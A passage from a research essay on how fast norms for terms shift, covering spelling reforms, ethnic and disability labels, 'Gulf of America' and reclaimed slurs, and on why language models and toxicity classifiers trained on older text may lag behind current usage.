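Copying alone does not change the expected shares, so only the institution and the committed authors move them. The gap between the current share and the final one therefore shrinks by the same proportion every year, at a rate that depends largely on γ.

For the Academy's reforms, the best fit was γ = 0.2, which halves the remaining gap in about three years. For American spelling it was 0.02, and halving the gap takes about thirty years. For the verb endings and the American expressions, which had no authority behind them, γ was practically zero. In the model, these changes come from authors who always choose the rising form, about one in 200 for the verbs. The ending *-ra* rose from about 20% of uses to about 80% over two hundred years.

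A spelling that the Academy ordered had an average share of 42% in the year of the reform. On the fitted curve, that share reaches about 65% after two and a half years and 90% after nine. The fitted share of an American spelling that has just overtaken its British rival rises from 50% to only about 58% in the next ten years. Even closely related forms can change at very different times. For example, "behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours".

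The equation's growth is fastest at the start and slows from there, so it lacks the slow early phase of an S-curve. Amato and colleagues begin the formal cases at the date of the reform and the American spellings when the new form takes the lead, so for those two groups the fit provides little evidence about how a change begins. That evidence would be most useful for a model trained during the early years of a change.

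The researchers also included only changes that historical records show happened. This excludes proposals that failed, or that stalled as "African American" did, so the study can't show how likely a new term is to be adopted. Spelling is also an easy case because nobody feels insulted by *quando*. Offence might speed up a change by giving people a reason to switch, or slow it down if speakers resent being corrected. The ranking of formal authority, informal authority and no authority seems likely to carry over to terms for people, but the number of years may well not.

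### Frequency is not approval

Most of these measurements count how often people used a word, which is an indirect measure of whether they thought it acceptable. For example, *Rosa's Law* required agencies, when they amended their regulations, to state clearly that intellectual disability was formerly called "mental retardation", so every agency that complied printed the rejected term again. AAIDD, the professional association that promoted the new term, also keeps historical documents containing the old one on its website, where it explains that readers can understand the language in its historical or legal context. A program that counted words would record all of this as continued use.

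Books raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Quando* still appears in Spanish books from 1954 and 1977 because they reproduce old documents. The Google collection that Amato and colleagues used holds about 4% of all books ever printed, and it counts each word equally, whether it comes from a forgotten pamphlet or a bestseller. Scientific texts make up a growing share of the collection after 1900, which could distort later trends in English. The researchers reply that 71% of their American changes came before 1900 and that later ones behaved similarly. That is a reasonable defence for spelling, but it would be less reassuring for a medical term, which scientists may keep or drop at a different time from other writers.

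In edited news, a few people's decisions can look like a change in a whole society. When the editors of the *New York Times* decided to capitalise "Negro" in 1930, the number of capitals in the paper jumped, though no reader had to change their mind. The newspaper counts for "African American" are also less reliable because many of the early examples were names of organisations. News is still useful evidence of what editors consider safe to print, but usually not of what readers would say at home.

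Surveys come closer because people answer directly, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In Gallup's December 2000 poll, 66% of Black respondents said the choice of term made no difference when given that option. In a study of more than 2,300 Black Americans from 1998 to 2000, which did not offer that option, 48% preferred "black", 49% preferred "African-American", and only 3% volunteered no preference or no opinion. A developer who used the second result to decide which term to avoid might think the community was evenly divided, when most of its members don't mind. Neither question measured which term offends people. The 1979–80 survey included a question about unacceptable terms, so it is probably the most useful one here.

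### Setting these speeds beside a model's life

A model starts to go out of date when its training data end, which is before anyone can use it. Claude Fable 5.1 became available about three months after that point. An older model, Claude 3 Opus, had data up to August 2023. Anthropic released it in March 2024 and withdrew it from its developer service in January 2026, about 29 months after the data ended. The gap is much shorter for operators who always move to the newest model, and it may be much longer for those who run downloaded weights, because no company can withdraw a copy that someone else has downloaded.

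A model lifespan of 29 months is a convenient yardstick. On an S-curve, the most that usage can shift in L years is 2/(1 + exp(−kL/2)) − 1, when the period is centered on the midpoint. With k = 0.5, usage rises 29 points over 29 months, from 35% to 65%. With the rough estimate of k for "Black" in survey questions, it rises 57 points, from 22% to 78%. A model with that lifespan could have started when "Negro" was clearly standard in surveys and ended when it was clearly outdated. If the model's data had ended when "Black" was at 90%, it would have missed only nine more points.

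Decrees and sudden shifts on a single platform regularly leave models out of date. A model whose data ended in October 2022 had no record of "mpox" on the day the WHO adopted it, and one whose data ended in December 2024 had no record of the surge that followed Musk's post. Fast campaigns such as the one for "Black" can also leave a model out of date, but only if the period of fastest change falls while the model is in use. Slower campaigns mostly do not. American spelling changed so gradually that a model could have missed about two points in 29 months, and many generations of models would have been replaced before the Spanish verb endings changed places.

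Institutions adopt new terms at different speeds, so how soon a model's wording goes out of date depends on who is using it. Suppose a model's training data ended in September 2010, just before Rosa's Law, and its developer withdrew the model 29 months later, in February 2013. The model's older term would have been out of date for nearly all of that time for someone drafting federal education law, but it would have matched the official listings throughout for someone filling in a Social Security claim.

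Even a slow change can leave a newly released model out of date, because much of its training text is older than the cut-off, as Lazaridou and colleagues' news collection showed. If a new term follows a curve with k = 0.5 and has reached 50% of usage when the data end, it accounts for less than 8% in text from five years earlier. A model that learned mainly from that older text would favour the old term from the day of its release, even if the norm never changed again.

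## Whose norm counts when speakers disagree?

Members of a group disagree about some terms, either with each other or with the doctors, editors and officials who write about them, and the disagreement can last for years. A model can't simply match "the current norm" for such a term, because several norms are current at once. An S-curve doesn't fit these cases, because it models speakers as one community moving from an old word to a new one.

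### "Latinx"

"Latinx" is a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". Supporters value it because it includes people who feel left out by a choice between masculine and feminine forms. Critics see it as an imposition by English speakers and object that it breaks the rules of Spanish. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,078 Hispanic adults in November 2023 and reported the results in *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (2024). It found that 47% had heard of the word, up from 23% in 2019, but only 4% had ever used it for themselves. Of those who had heard of it, 75% said people should not use it for the Hispanic or Latino population, up from 65%.

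The 75% figure excludes people who did not know the word. About 35% of all Hispanic adults knew it and rejected it, up from about 15% in 2019. This rise could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if about 85% of the people who learned the word after 2019 rejected it from the start.

Pew asked again in October 2025, for *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them*. This time 54% preferred "Hispanic" as the name for the whole group, 30% preferred "Latino", and 14% had no preference. "Latinx" and "Latine", a newer gender-neutral form, got 1% each. People of South American origin instead preferred "Latino" to "Hispanic", by 53% to 31%. In Pew's 2023 survey, 65% of those aged 65 and over preferred "Hispanic", compared with 43% of those under 30. Gay, lesbian and bisexual adults were more likely than others to have called themselves Latinx, but only 13%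 had done so.

As with "Black" and "African American", the wording of the question affects the answer. In a 2021 Gallup poll, 57% of Hispanic adults said it didn't matter to them which term people used. In the 2025 survey, 53% most often described themselves by their family's country or place of origin, with labels such as "Cuban" or "Mexican American".

### "Autistic person" and "person with autism"

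Person-first language, such as "person with autism", is meant to emphasise that people are more than their disabilities. *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community* (Bosman and Thijs, 2023) notes that many government bodies recommend it. Identity-first language, such as "autistic person", treats autism as part of who someone is. The paper quotes the advocate Lydia X. Z. Brown, who argues that anyone who needs "linguistic gymnastics" to remember that autistic people are people didn't believe it in the first place.

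In the United States, autistic adults and professionals tend to prefer opposite terms. Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman, in *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language*, surveyed 728 people, including 299 autistic adults, of whom 87% preferred identity-first terms for themselves and 13% preferred person-first terms. The 207 professionals were more likely to use and favour person-first terms. According to DO-IT's *What are language preferences regarding autism?* (2025), most parents in the same survey preferred identity-first terms, while other relatives and friends tended to prefer person-first terms. People with no connection to autism were split about evenly.

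Dutch preferences differ from the American result. For *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022) asked 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands which term they preferred, and 68.3% chose one that put the person first, as did 82.5% of the parents they asked. A translation system that applied the American preference to Dutch would go against the majority there.

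*Preferences for Identity-First and Person-First Language* (Schuck, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies with 6,350 autistic participants and found no consensus. Of the 14 studies that asked for a preferred term, 10 found more support for identity-first language, but even in those, between 4% and 39% of participants favoured person-first terms. Seven studies asked which terms were acceptable, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. Depending on the study, between 5% and 53% of participants accepted person-first terms, and about 40% to 97% accepted identity-first ones. Whether "person with autism" looks harmless or outdated therefore depends largely on which study a developer consults.

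### One gulf, two official names

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14172*, signed on 20 January 2025, renamed the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" for federal purposes, including maps and contracts. The detailed instruction covers only the US continental shelf, up to the boundary with Mexico and Cuba. But the order also required the Secretary of the Interior to remove all references to the Gulf of Mexico from the federal database of place names.

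News organisations could choose which name to use, and most large ones kept the old one. Nieman Lab's *Trump wants news outlets to get on board with “Gulf of America”* (2025) lists the practice of nine outlets, none of which planned to switch completely. The Associated Press (AP) kept "Gulf of Mexico" and acknowledged the new name, saying that readers around the world must be able to recognise a place. The *New York Times* cited settled, common usage. The *Los Angeles Times* argued that a president has no authority to rename places outside the country. Gannett, the publisher of *USA Today*, used both names. Fox News and Breitbart adopted the new one. The outlets' reasons could lead to different decisions later. If most Americans came to say "Gulf of America", the *New York Times* would have a reason to switch, but the *Los Angeles Times* would not.

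Google Maps shows "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico, and both names to everyone else (Michigan Public, 2025). Google locates app users from data such as their phone's SIM card and network.

The choice can have consequences for the writer. The White House barred AP reporters from some events because the agency would not change its style, and in June 2025 a court let the ban stand for the time being (Axios, 2025, *Appeals court allows White House AP ban to continue*). Alabama has since passed a law requiring state and local governments to use the new name, and critics call the law a "gag order" (Yaffee, 2026, *Leftist New York group calls Alabama's 'Gulf of America' law*). Will Dahlberg led the Birmingham public radio station WBHM, where he had worked for 14 years, until the law passed (Folkenflik, 2026, *He loved his public radio job*).

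Telling a model to use neutral terms would not settle whether it should write "Gulf of Mexico" or "Gulf of America". The White House accused the AP of telling "lies" by keeping the old name, while Nieman Lab's writer thought adopting the new one now looked like "preemptive surrender". Giving both names, as Gannett does, is clumsier but probably the closest a writer can get to neutrality.

### Disagreement about reclaimed slurs

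Members of the same community can disagree about a single post that contains a reclaimed slur. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, tested this with 300 online posts, 100 each for the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. Twenty-one people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities completed the task, each judging posts with one of the words. Going by the totals in the analysis, six people labelled the f-word posts, six the n-word posts and nine the b-word posts, though one passage of the paper gives nine for the f-word and six for the b-word.

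The annotators answered seven questions about each post, including whether the use was derogatory and whom it was aimed at. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

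An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Two people who each flag half the posts at random will disagree on about half of them. If two people who each flag half the posts disagree on only 40%, α is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. Across the seven questions, α averaged about 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The highest value for any single question was 0.33, for whether a use of the b-word was derogatory.

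Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 90% of answers are "yes", the disagreement expected by chance is only 18%, so annotators who disagree 15% of the time get an α of only 0.17. This may partly explain the α of −0.06 on whether to report outsiders' posts containing the n-word, since most annotators may well have wanted those posts reported. It can't be the full explanation, because raw agreement was low too. All the annotators agreed on the kind of reclamation in only 3% to 7% of posts, and in almost all of those they agreed that there was none.

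Some of the disagreement came from unclear posts. One annotator thought a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. In other posts, the b-word meant a dog, or the f-word was British slang for a cigarette.

Interviews with seven annotators suggest that personal history explains part of the remaining disagreement. One trans participant did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. Those who discussed the b-word said that older speakers mostly used it as an insult, while younger ones were more likely to reclaim it. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it, and one distinguished the -a form, which people more often reclaim, from the -er form.

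The researchers recruited a small, unusual sample through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people in AI research, and they don't claim that the results apply to whole communities. The study is good evidence that shared membership doesn't guarantee agreement, but its α values are not estimates for Black or queer people in general.

The researchers also compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that was given only the text. They took the difference between its "identity attack" score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

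| Average gap | n-word | f-word | b-word | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the author is in the group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| If the author is an outsider | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If a community were evenly split on every post, panels of six would differ from the true share by about 0.16 on average by chance alone, so most of these figures are hard to interpret. The 0.42 for the n-word is too large to dismiss as an effect of panel size. No n-word post scored below 0.40, so the service scored these posts as if an outsider had written them.

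*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) tested whether clues about a post's author help a classifier recognise reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The researchers trained a model to recognise signs of LGBTQ+ affiliation in posts and user biographies, then combined it with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. The combination did no better than an ordinary classifier, but the ordinary classifier already had the biographies as input, so the result doesn't show that biographies are useless. *IYKYK* opposes predicting authors' identities at all, because the practice supports surveillance.

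### Smaller groups within a community

A model can also work less well for some parts of a community than for others. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 examples of more than 500 queer slang terms from subtitles, Reddit posts and podcasts. They tested how well small language models, trained on 25 mixtures of text, predicted the examples. Predictions were worst for non-binary and drag slang, and worse for African-American and Latine slang than for terms with no particular ethnic association.

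Veloso and colleagues tested toxicity classifiers on examples that annotators had all judged harmless. One classifier flagged 7.81% of them and another flagged 31.16%, including drag expressions such as "throw shade" as well as reclaimed slurs. The first classifier gave its highest scores to gay men's slang, while the second gave its highest scores to bisexual women's slang. An average for "queer language" would hide both patterns. The researchers tested only small models and caution that larger ones may behave differently.

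### Choosing whom to follow

A model can learn to understand every term in use, but when it writes, it has to pick one. The people a term describes have a strong claim to choose it. In the American autism survey, this would mean following autistic people's preference over that of professionals, which seems right when the question is what to call autistic people. But a survey majority represents only those who took part, and Schuck and colleagues note that the autism studies probably included few people with an intellectual disability. Always using the majority's term would also mean overriding the choice of someone who calls herself Latinx.

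When speakers disagree about a term, a model can use the wording preferred by the person it is addressing. DO-IT advises people to ask an autistic person which wording they prefer, and a model that adopts the answer in a private conversation imposes it on nobody else. This doesn't help with a leaflet for thousands of readers, who may prefer different terms. A model also shouldn't copy a user's word for other people, such as the r-word for a colleague.

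Style guides have the advantage that anyone can look up the rule. Many American newsrooms follow the AP's guide by default, so their editors would know what to expect from a model that did the same. But guides can conflict with the preferences of the people they describe. Taboas and colleagues found that professionals' use of person-first language matched the published guidance, while most autistic adults preferred identity-first language.

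When the main aim is to be understood, the general public's usage is often the best guide. In 2023, 79% of Hispanic adults had not heard of "Latine", so a health notice addressed to "Latine residents" might puzzle many of its intended readers. But a familiar word can still be a bad one. "Mongolism" was the familiar term in 1961, when a group of scientists objected to it in a letter to the *Lancet*.

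Operators may have obligations that a model's developer knows nothing about. A federal agency drafting a contract needs "Gulf of America", while an AP editor needs "Gulf of Mexico", and each can put the rule in a system prompt. These rules cause problems when they change somebody else's words. Arkansas's governor banned "Latinx" from state documents in 2023. If a model in a state office summarised a letter from a group with "Latinx" in its name and changed the name without noting the change, the summary would be wrong.

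When a model writes, a reasonable order of precedence is probably the operator's rule, then the addressee's stated preference about themselves, then the preference of most of the named group. Penalising other people's words needs a stricter standard, because a wrong decision can silence someone. A moderator who removes a post because of a single word should have evidence that nearly everyone in the group objects to that use, and the *IYKYK* annotators agreed far less than that on reclaimed slurs.

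### Telling drift from disagreement

Suppose a model whose training data ended in December 2024 still writes "Gulf of Mexico". This is drift for a federal agency, whose norm changed after the cut-off, but not for the AP, whose norm stayed the same. Evaluators therefore have to specify which community's norm they are using before they can count the term as an error.

The date of a name change needs the same care, even when a government orders the change. President Trump signed the order on 20 January 2025, and Nieman Lab dates the official federal change to 24 January. But the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025) reports that on 7 February the Secretary of the Interior signed the order to rename the gulf in the federal database. Google changed its maps on 10 February.

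A model's usage can conflict with a community's even when the community's own usage hasn't changed. A model that calls all Hispanic Americans "Latinx" is at odds with nearly all of them, but in Pew's surveys no more than 4% had ever used the word for themselves, so the model can't be following a norm they once shared. It more likely learned the word from the academics, journalists and organisations that used it. Newer training data might not help if it came from the same kinds of writers.

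To demonstrate drift, researchers would need to put the same question to comparable samples of one community before and after the model's cut-off. If they asked Hispanic adults over 65 before it and those under 30 after it, support for "Hispanic" could appear to fall from 65% to 43% without anybody changing their mind. Small panels can also make opinion appear to shift. If a community is evenly split over whether to report a post, two independent panels of six will differ by at least two votes about 39% of the time, even if both vote on the same day.

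## Do frozen language models write and reason with the norms of an earlier date?

A frozen model can favour an outdated term even when its training data contain plenty of text with the current one, because the model learns from the whole collection and much of any large collection is old. Grieve and colleagues argue that a collection of texts represents the smallest variety of language that covers all of them. By that definition, web pages written between 2008 and 2026 represent the English of that whole period rather than the English of 2026.

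### Why a model can lag behind its own cut-off

Suppose an old term and a new one compete, and a developer sorts every use of either term in the training data by age.

| Text | Share of the corpus | New term's share in that text | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 10% | 5 points |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 15 points |
| Recent | 20% | 90% | 18 points |
| Whole corpus | 100% | | 38% |

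A model that matches this mixture uses the new term 38% of the time, although recent writers use it 90% of the time. Recent text would have to make up nearly two-fifths of the corpus for the model to use the new term even half the time.

Many services lower a setting called temperature to make a model's output less random, which can widen the gap because it favours the likelier words. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the new term 38% of the time. At 0.5, the odds are squared and the share falls to about 27%. At 0, the model always picks the likelier word, so it never uses the new term. These figures assume that nothing in the prompt suggests a date. A question about last month's news resembles recent text, so the model may answer it in more recent vocabulary.

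Preference training can then move the new term's share in either direction. If raters consistently favour answers with the new term, and training multiplies its odds by 15, the share rises from 38% to about 90%. If they favour the old term just as strongly, perhaps because they learned it as the polite word, the share drops to about 4%. Raters who don't care which term is used can still shift the share by accident. For example, they may like formal answers, and formal writing may have kept the old term for longer.

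Training data can be older than a developer's stated dates suggest. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and found the month whose versions each model predicted best, which they call the model's effective cut-off. For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, this cut-off was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. For the RedPajamas model it fell in 2019, even though the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

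Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New crawls of the web pick up a lot of old material, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Software for removing duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so many old versions of an article can survive alongside the newest one. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia itself from its training data, but the model still predicted the articles best as they stood around January 2020, because it had learned from copies elsewhere. Model size made no difference to the effective cut-off within the two model families the researchers checked.

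With *New York Times* articles, by contrast, the measured date agreed with the end of the training data. News articles usually stay unchanged after publication, while an encyclopedia entry goes through hundreds of versions. The lag may therefore be worst in reference text, where many people would look up the accepted name of an illness. However, the study scored only the first few hundred words of each article, and two versions of an opening can differ in much more than terminology. The models are also several years old, and developers may since have become better at removing old copies.

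### Early evidence from news

Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models' predictions got worse as text moved further beyond their training period. Predictions of proper nouns and numbers declined fastest, and predictions about politics and sport declined faster than those about lifestyle. In the larger of the two news collections, about 27% of the distinct words in a typical month's articles had never appeared in the training period. Making a model larger did not fix the decline, since a model with more recent training data could outperform one 60% larger without it. The same decline occurred in German news.

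Research on outdated models began with these results, but they mix two problems that matter differently for usage norms. The older model did badly on "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England, because the word appeared rarely or never in its training data. A model that writes "mental retardation" today was trained on many examples of both that term and its replacement, but it gives the older term too much weight. Lazaridou and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises in both cases and so can't distinguish them.

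### One answer for two different years

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can tell the attitudes of one period from those of another. It used the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which have asked people in many countries the same questions for decades. Each test item pairs an older and a newer year in which the same question was asked in the same country. The 10,360 pairs cover 408 questions and 72 countries, with surveys from 1985 to 2022. Six models estimated what percentage of people had chosen each answer. The oldest was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

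To compare two sets of percentages, Saha and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. With K evenly spaced options, the distance between distributions p and q is

W(p, q) = [ |Fp(1) − Fq(1)| + … + |Fp(K−1) − Fq(K−1)| ] ÷ (K − 1)

where Fp(j) is the share of people in p who chose option j or any option before it. W is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when everyone has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

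In one question, people in Bangladesh rated army rule as very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad. The shares, in that order, were 1.0%, 5.8%, 23.1% and 70.1% in 1996, and 13.1%, 25.9%, 22.2% and 38.9% in 2018. The running totals after each of the first three options differ between the two years by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, which average to a W of about 0.25. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that scored only the most common answer would have shown no change.

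The researchers called a pair stable if W was at most 0.03 (2,607 pairs) and called the shift very strong if W was at least 0.20 (390 pairs). For each model, they also dropped about a quarter of the material, where the model's answer without a date was furthest from every available survey, so that ignorance about a country would not count as a failure to follow change.

When the prompt named no year, the models' answers were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases, to the oldest in about 37%, and to one in between in the rest. Picking a survey at random would give a similar result, so these figures are not strong evidence that models are out of date. The researchers made this comparison only for Llama 3.3. Its answers best matched the newest survey 55% of the time when there were two surveys to choose from, against 50% by chance, and 36% of the time when there were three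 or more, against 31% by chance. The undated answers therefore lean towards the present, but too slightly to be much use to anyone who needs current attitudes.

When prompts were dated, the models gave much the same answer for both dates. Among pairs in which attitudes had shifted, both answers were closest to the same year's survey in 80% to 87% of cases, while each answer was closest to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15%. The shared year was the newer one in 41% to 45% of shifted pairs and the older one in 38% to 42%, so the models had not settled on an earlier date.

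When attitudes had shifted very strongly between two years, the models gave identical answers for both years in 10% to 33% of pairs. When the answers differed, they usually differed in the right direction, but the typical difference was only 26% to 40% of the real one. The models also predicted noticeable change in 30% to 36% of stable pairs, where attitudes had changed little or not at all.

Naming a year generally did little to improve the estimates. Compared with the undated answer, it moved the estimate closer to that year's survey in 20% to 44% of cases and further away in 25% to 44%. In most of the remaining cases, the answer did not change. The exception was the older year of a pair with a very strong shift, where naming the year helped in 49% to 64% of cases and hurt in 20% to 29%. This reduced W by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, a small gain given that the two surveys in such a pair are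 at least 0.20 apart. Naming the newer year had almost no effect, however large the shift.

The models followed some changes much better than others. On World Values Survey questions about democracy and political engagement, their estimates for both years were within 0.10 of the surveys in 71% of pairs when attitudes were stable, and in 17% when attitudes had shifted strongly or very strongly. On family questions in the other survey, their estimates were right for both years in 40% of pairs with shifts that large. For stable attitudes in the World Values Survey, the models did about as well in the Middle East and North Africa as in Western countries, but after large shifts they were right for both years in 16% of pairs there and 35% in the West. A developer who checked only one recent survey could easily miss this.

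*ChronoCulture* measures how well models predict attitudes, so it provides no direct evidence about which terms they use. It also doesn't test change after the training cut-off, because its last surveys date from 2022 and the training data of all six models very probably run past that year. Missing recent text therefore can't explain the models' failure to separate the two years. If a model does this badly with changes that its training data covered, there is little reason to expect it to infer later changes unaided.

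### Why other studies found models closer to the present

Two other studies seem at first to contradict this result. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models' answers to 75 questions with three rounds of the World Values Survey, covering 2005 to 2022. The models were prompted for their own distribution of opinion, not an estimate for a named country and year. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models whose results the study plotted over time, were closest to the newest round.

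The result applies only to countries that each model already matched fairly well, and the researchers seem to have chosen these by how well the model matched the newest round, which would favour that round in the comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest that models match recent opinion because people rated their answers recently, or because recent text is easier to find online. Neither explanation was tested, though both are plausible, and the first is the upward push from preference training described above.

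*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) placed 40 countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. A country's position depends on its people's answers to ten survey questions. GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash then answered the same questions on behalf of each country.

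When the prompt named a country but no year, the models placed the country 0.15 to 0.24 units from its position in the newest survey, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. Averaged over the 36 countries that had moved noticeably, every model's answers fitted the newest survey best and older ones progressively worse. For individual countries, however, the newest survey was the best match in only 36% of cases for Claude, 42% for GPT and about 57% for Gemini and Qwen. On average, the best match was 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the newest survey.

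Those lags probably overstate how far behind the models are, because random error can make an older survey the best match but can't produce a match later than the newest survey. With three or four surveys per country, picking one at random would select the newest about 30% of the time and give an average lag of about 1.2 surveys. Claude's average lag was 0.97 surveys, with a margin of error that includes the average expected from random picks, while Gemini's and Qwen's were just under 0.7.

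The models also did not err consistently towards the past. Most of the 40 countries had moved towards secular values and self-expression. Three of the four models placed countries slightly too far towards tradition, the direction most countries had moved away from. But three also placed countries too far towards self-expression, somewhat further in the direction of change than the surveys showed.

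The averages and the country-by-country results can both be right, because a model can be closer to the old survey in most countries but closer to the new one on average. Suppose three countries each moved 0.30 units between the two surveys. In two of them, the model's answer is 0.14 from the old position and 0.16 from the new one. In the third, it is 0.28 from the old position and 0.02 from the new one. The average distance is then about 0.19 to the old positions and 0.11 to the new ones.

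The studies also measured different things. Daryani and colleagues combined ten questions into one position, so a model's mistakes on separate questions could cancel out. Saha and colleagues scored each question separately, so every mistake counted in full. Liu and colleagues left out the countries that the models matched badly. A model can easily be closest to the present on a broad average and still be off by several years on a particular question in a particular country, and users are likely to ask questions that specific.

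The two studies from 2026 agree on change over time. In the ten countries that Daryani and colleagues found had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 cases. Naming the year of the newest survey in the prompt changed the models' distance from that survey by less than 0.01 on average. The researchers point out that there was little room for change, because a prompt with no year already suggests the present, but naming the year did not correct the lag either.

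It is uncertain how much of this applies to terms. There are two reasons to expect models to be more up to date with terms than with attitudes. Style guides and news reports often state the new rule outright, whereas a model that predicts a survey has to estimate percentages that are missing from most of its training text. Raters can also see the word in the answer they are judging. But a model can still use an old term even if it can identify the current one when asked. The 38% in the example describes what the model writes when nobody asks about terminology. The same model might answer correctly if asked which term is acceptable, and then an evaluator who only asked about the rules would miss the fault.

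### Judging the past by the present

Franzese and colleagues warn that models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a word that is offensive now as if it had always been offensive. They attribute this to mostly recent training text and to post-training under modern moderation rules, but they did not measure how often it happens.

*ChronoCulture* measures this for attitudes, but not for words. In 41% to 45% of shifted pairs, both answers were closest to the newer survey, so the model was attributing later attitudes to an earlier population. In 38% to 42%, both were closest to the older survey, so it was attributing earlier attitudes to a later population. The two mistakes were almost equally common, and the same model made both.

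This mistake with terms matters most to people who work with old documents. A historian might ask a model to summarise the letters of a doctor who wrote "mongolism" in 1955, when it was the ordinary medical term. A model that applied today's norm could describe the doctor as hostile to the patients, or replace the word without marking the change. Either would mislead the historian, who may need to know which word the doctor used and whether it was unusual.

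If raters try to correct outdated vocabulary by marking down every answer that contains an old term, the model may learn to avoid the term in quotations and historical writing as well as in its own voice. Raters would need examples of both kinds of use, with instructions to accept the old term where the task calls for it. The more recent text in a training set can't fix the problem, because recent writers also discuss old terms mostly to reject them.

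### Which words do models choose?

The most direct test would ask models to write about a condition, group or place that the prompt doesn't name, and count the terms they use. Work on autism and addiction is similar but measures something else.

*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) asked models to find ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, in sentences. The framing of the prompt varied, and one version began by telling the model that it was "an autistic person", which is identity-first language. Most of the models were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The classification results can show whether a prompt's wording affects what a model considers prejudiced, but not which term for autistic people the model would have chosen, because the prompt already supplied one. A separate task had models rewrite text, which is closer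 to ordinary writing, although the original sentence still influences the choice of words.

Research on addiction has a similar limitation. *Words Matter* (2024) collected more than 1.2 million posts from Reddit communities that are not about drugs and found 3,207 that used stigmatising language about people who use substances. It then used language models to rewrite such posts more sympathetically, producing 1,649 pairs of originals and revisions. In one revision, the writer finds it hard to empathise with "individuals facing substance use challenges". The models could evidently produce gentler wording on request in 2024, but someone who asks for a less stigmatising version has already told the model that the usual words are a problem, and most users give no such hint.

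Neither study gives a figure comparable to the 38% in the corpus example, either for the models of 2025 and 2026 or for older ones. The claim that current models write with outdated terms is therefore mainly an inference from the age of their training data and from how they handle attitudes. Both make a lag plausible, but a developer can't use either to determine whether a given model writes "intellectual disability" 40% of the time or 99%.

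Renamed places and diseases would suit a direct count of old and new names, because the date of the official change is recorded. An evaluator could describe the 2022 outbreak of mpox without naming the disease, ask for a short news report, and compare the names used by models with different training cut-offs. The interesting cases would be models whose data ended in the year or two after the WHO's announcement, when both names were in use. For ethnic terms, the evaluator would also need to survey the group concerned, since a model that alternates between "Black" and "African American" may only be reflecting a norm that accepts both.

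The count would need about 385 independent answers to estimate a share near 50% to within five percentage points. Those answers would have to come from different prompts, because a small change in the prompt could change which term the model uses. The evaluator would also have to compare the result with recent text of the same kind. A model that writes the new term in 70% of its news reports uses it less than newspapers that write it 95% of the time, but it may use it more than their readers do.

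## Do toxicity classifiers go out of date?

A toxicity classifier scores people's posts rather than writing text, so the risk is that it scores them by the norms of the years when people labelled its training examples.

To build a toxicity classifier, a developer collects posts, has people label each as toxic or harmless, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The simplest classifiers give each word a weight and flag a post if its weights add up to a high enough total. Newer ones process the whole sentence but can still depend too heavily on single words. In a 2019 study cited by Franzese and colleagues, such models flagged harmless posts because they contained words for particular groups.

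When a norm changes, a classifier can miss a newly offensive use of a word. "Gammon", a British word for ham, became a political insult, and a classifier trained on posts that mostly used it about food will probably miss the insult. A classifier can also wrongly flag a newly accepted use, such as a reclaimed slur in a friendly post, because nearly every use in its training data was hostile.

Correcting a classifier's missed insults can cause false alarms, and vice versa. A classifier retrained on posts that use "gammon" as an insult may start to flag recipes. Franzese and colleagues suggest using their lexicon of 19 words to test moderation systems for both errors, for example with "curry" as a food and as an insult, but they don't report results for any classifier.

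### What the scores measure

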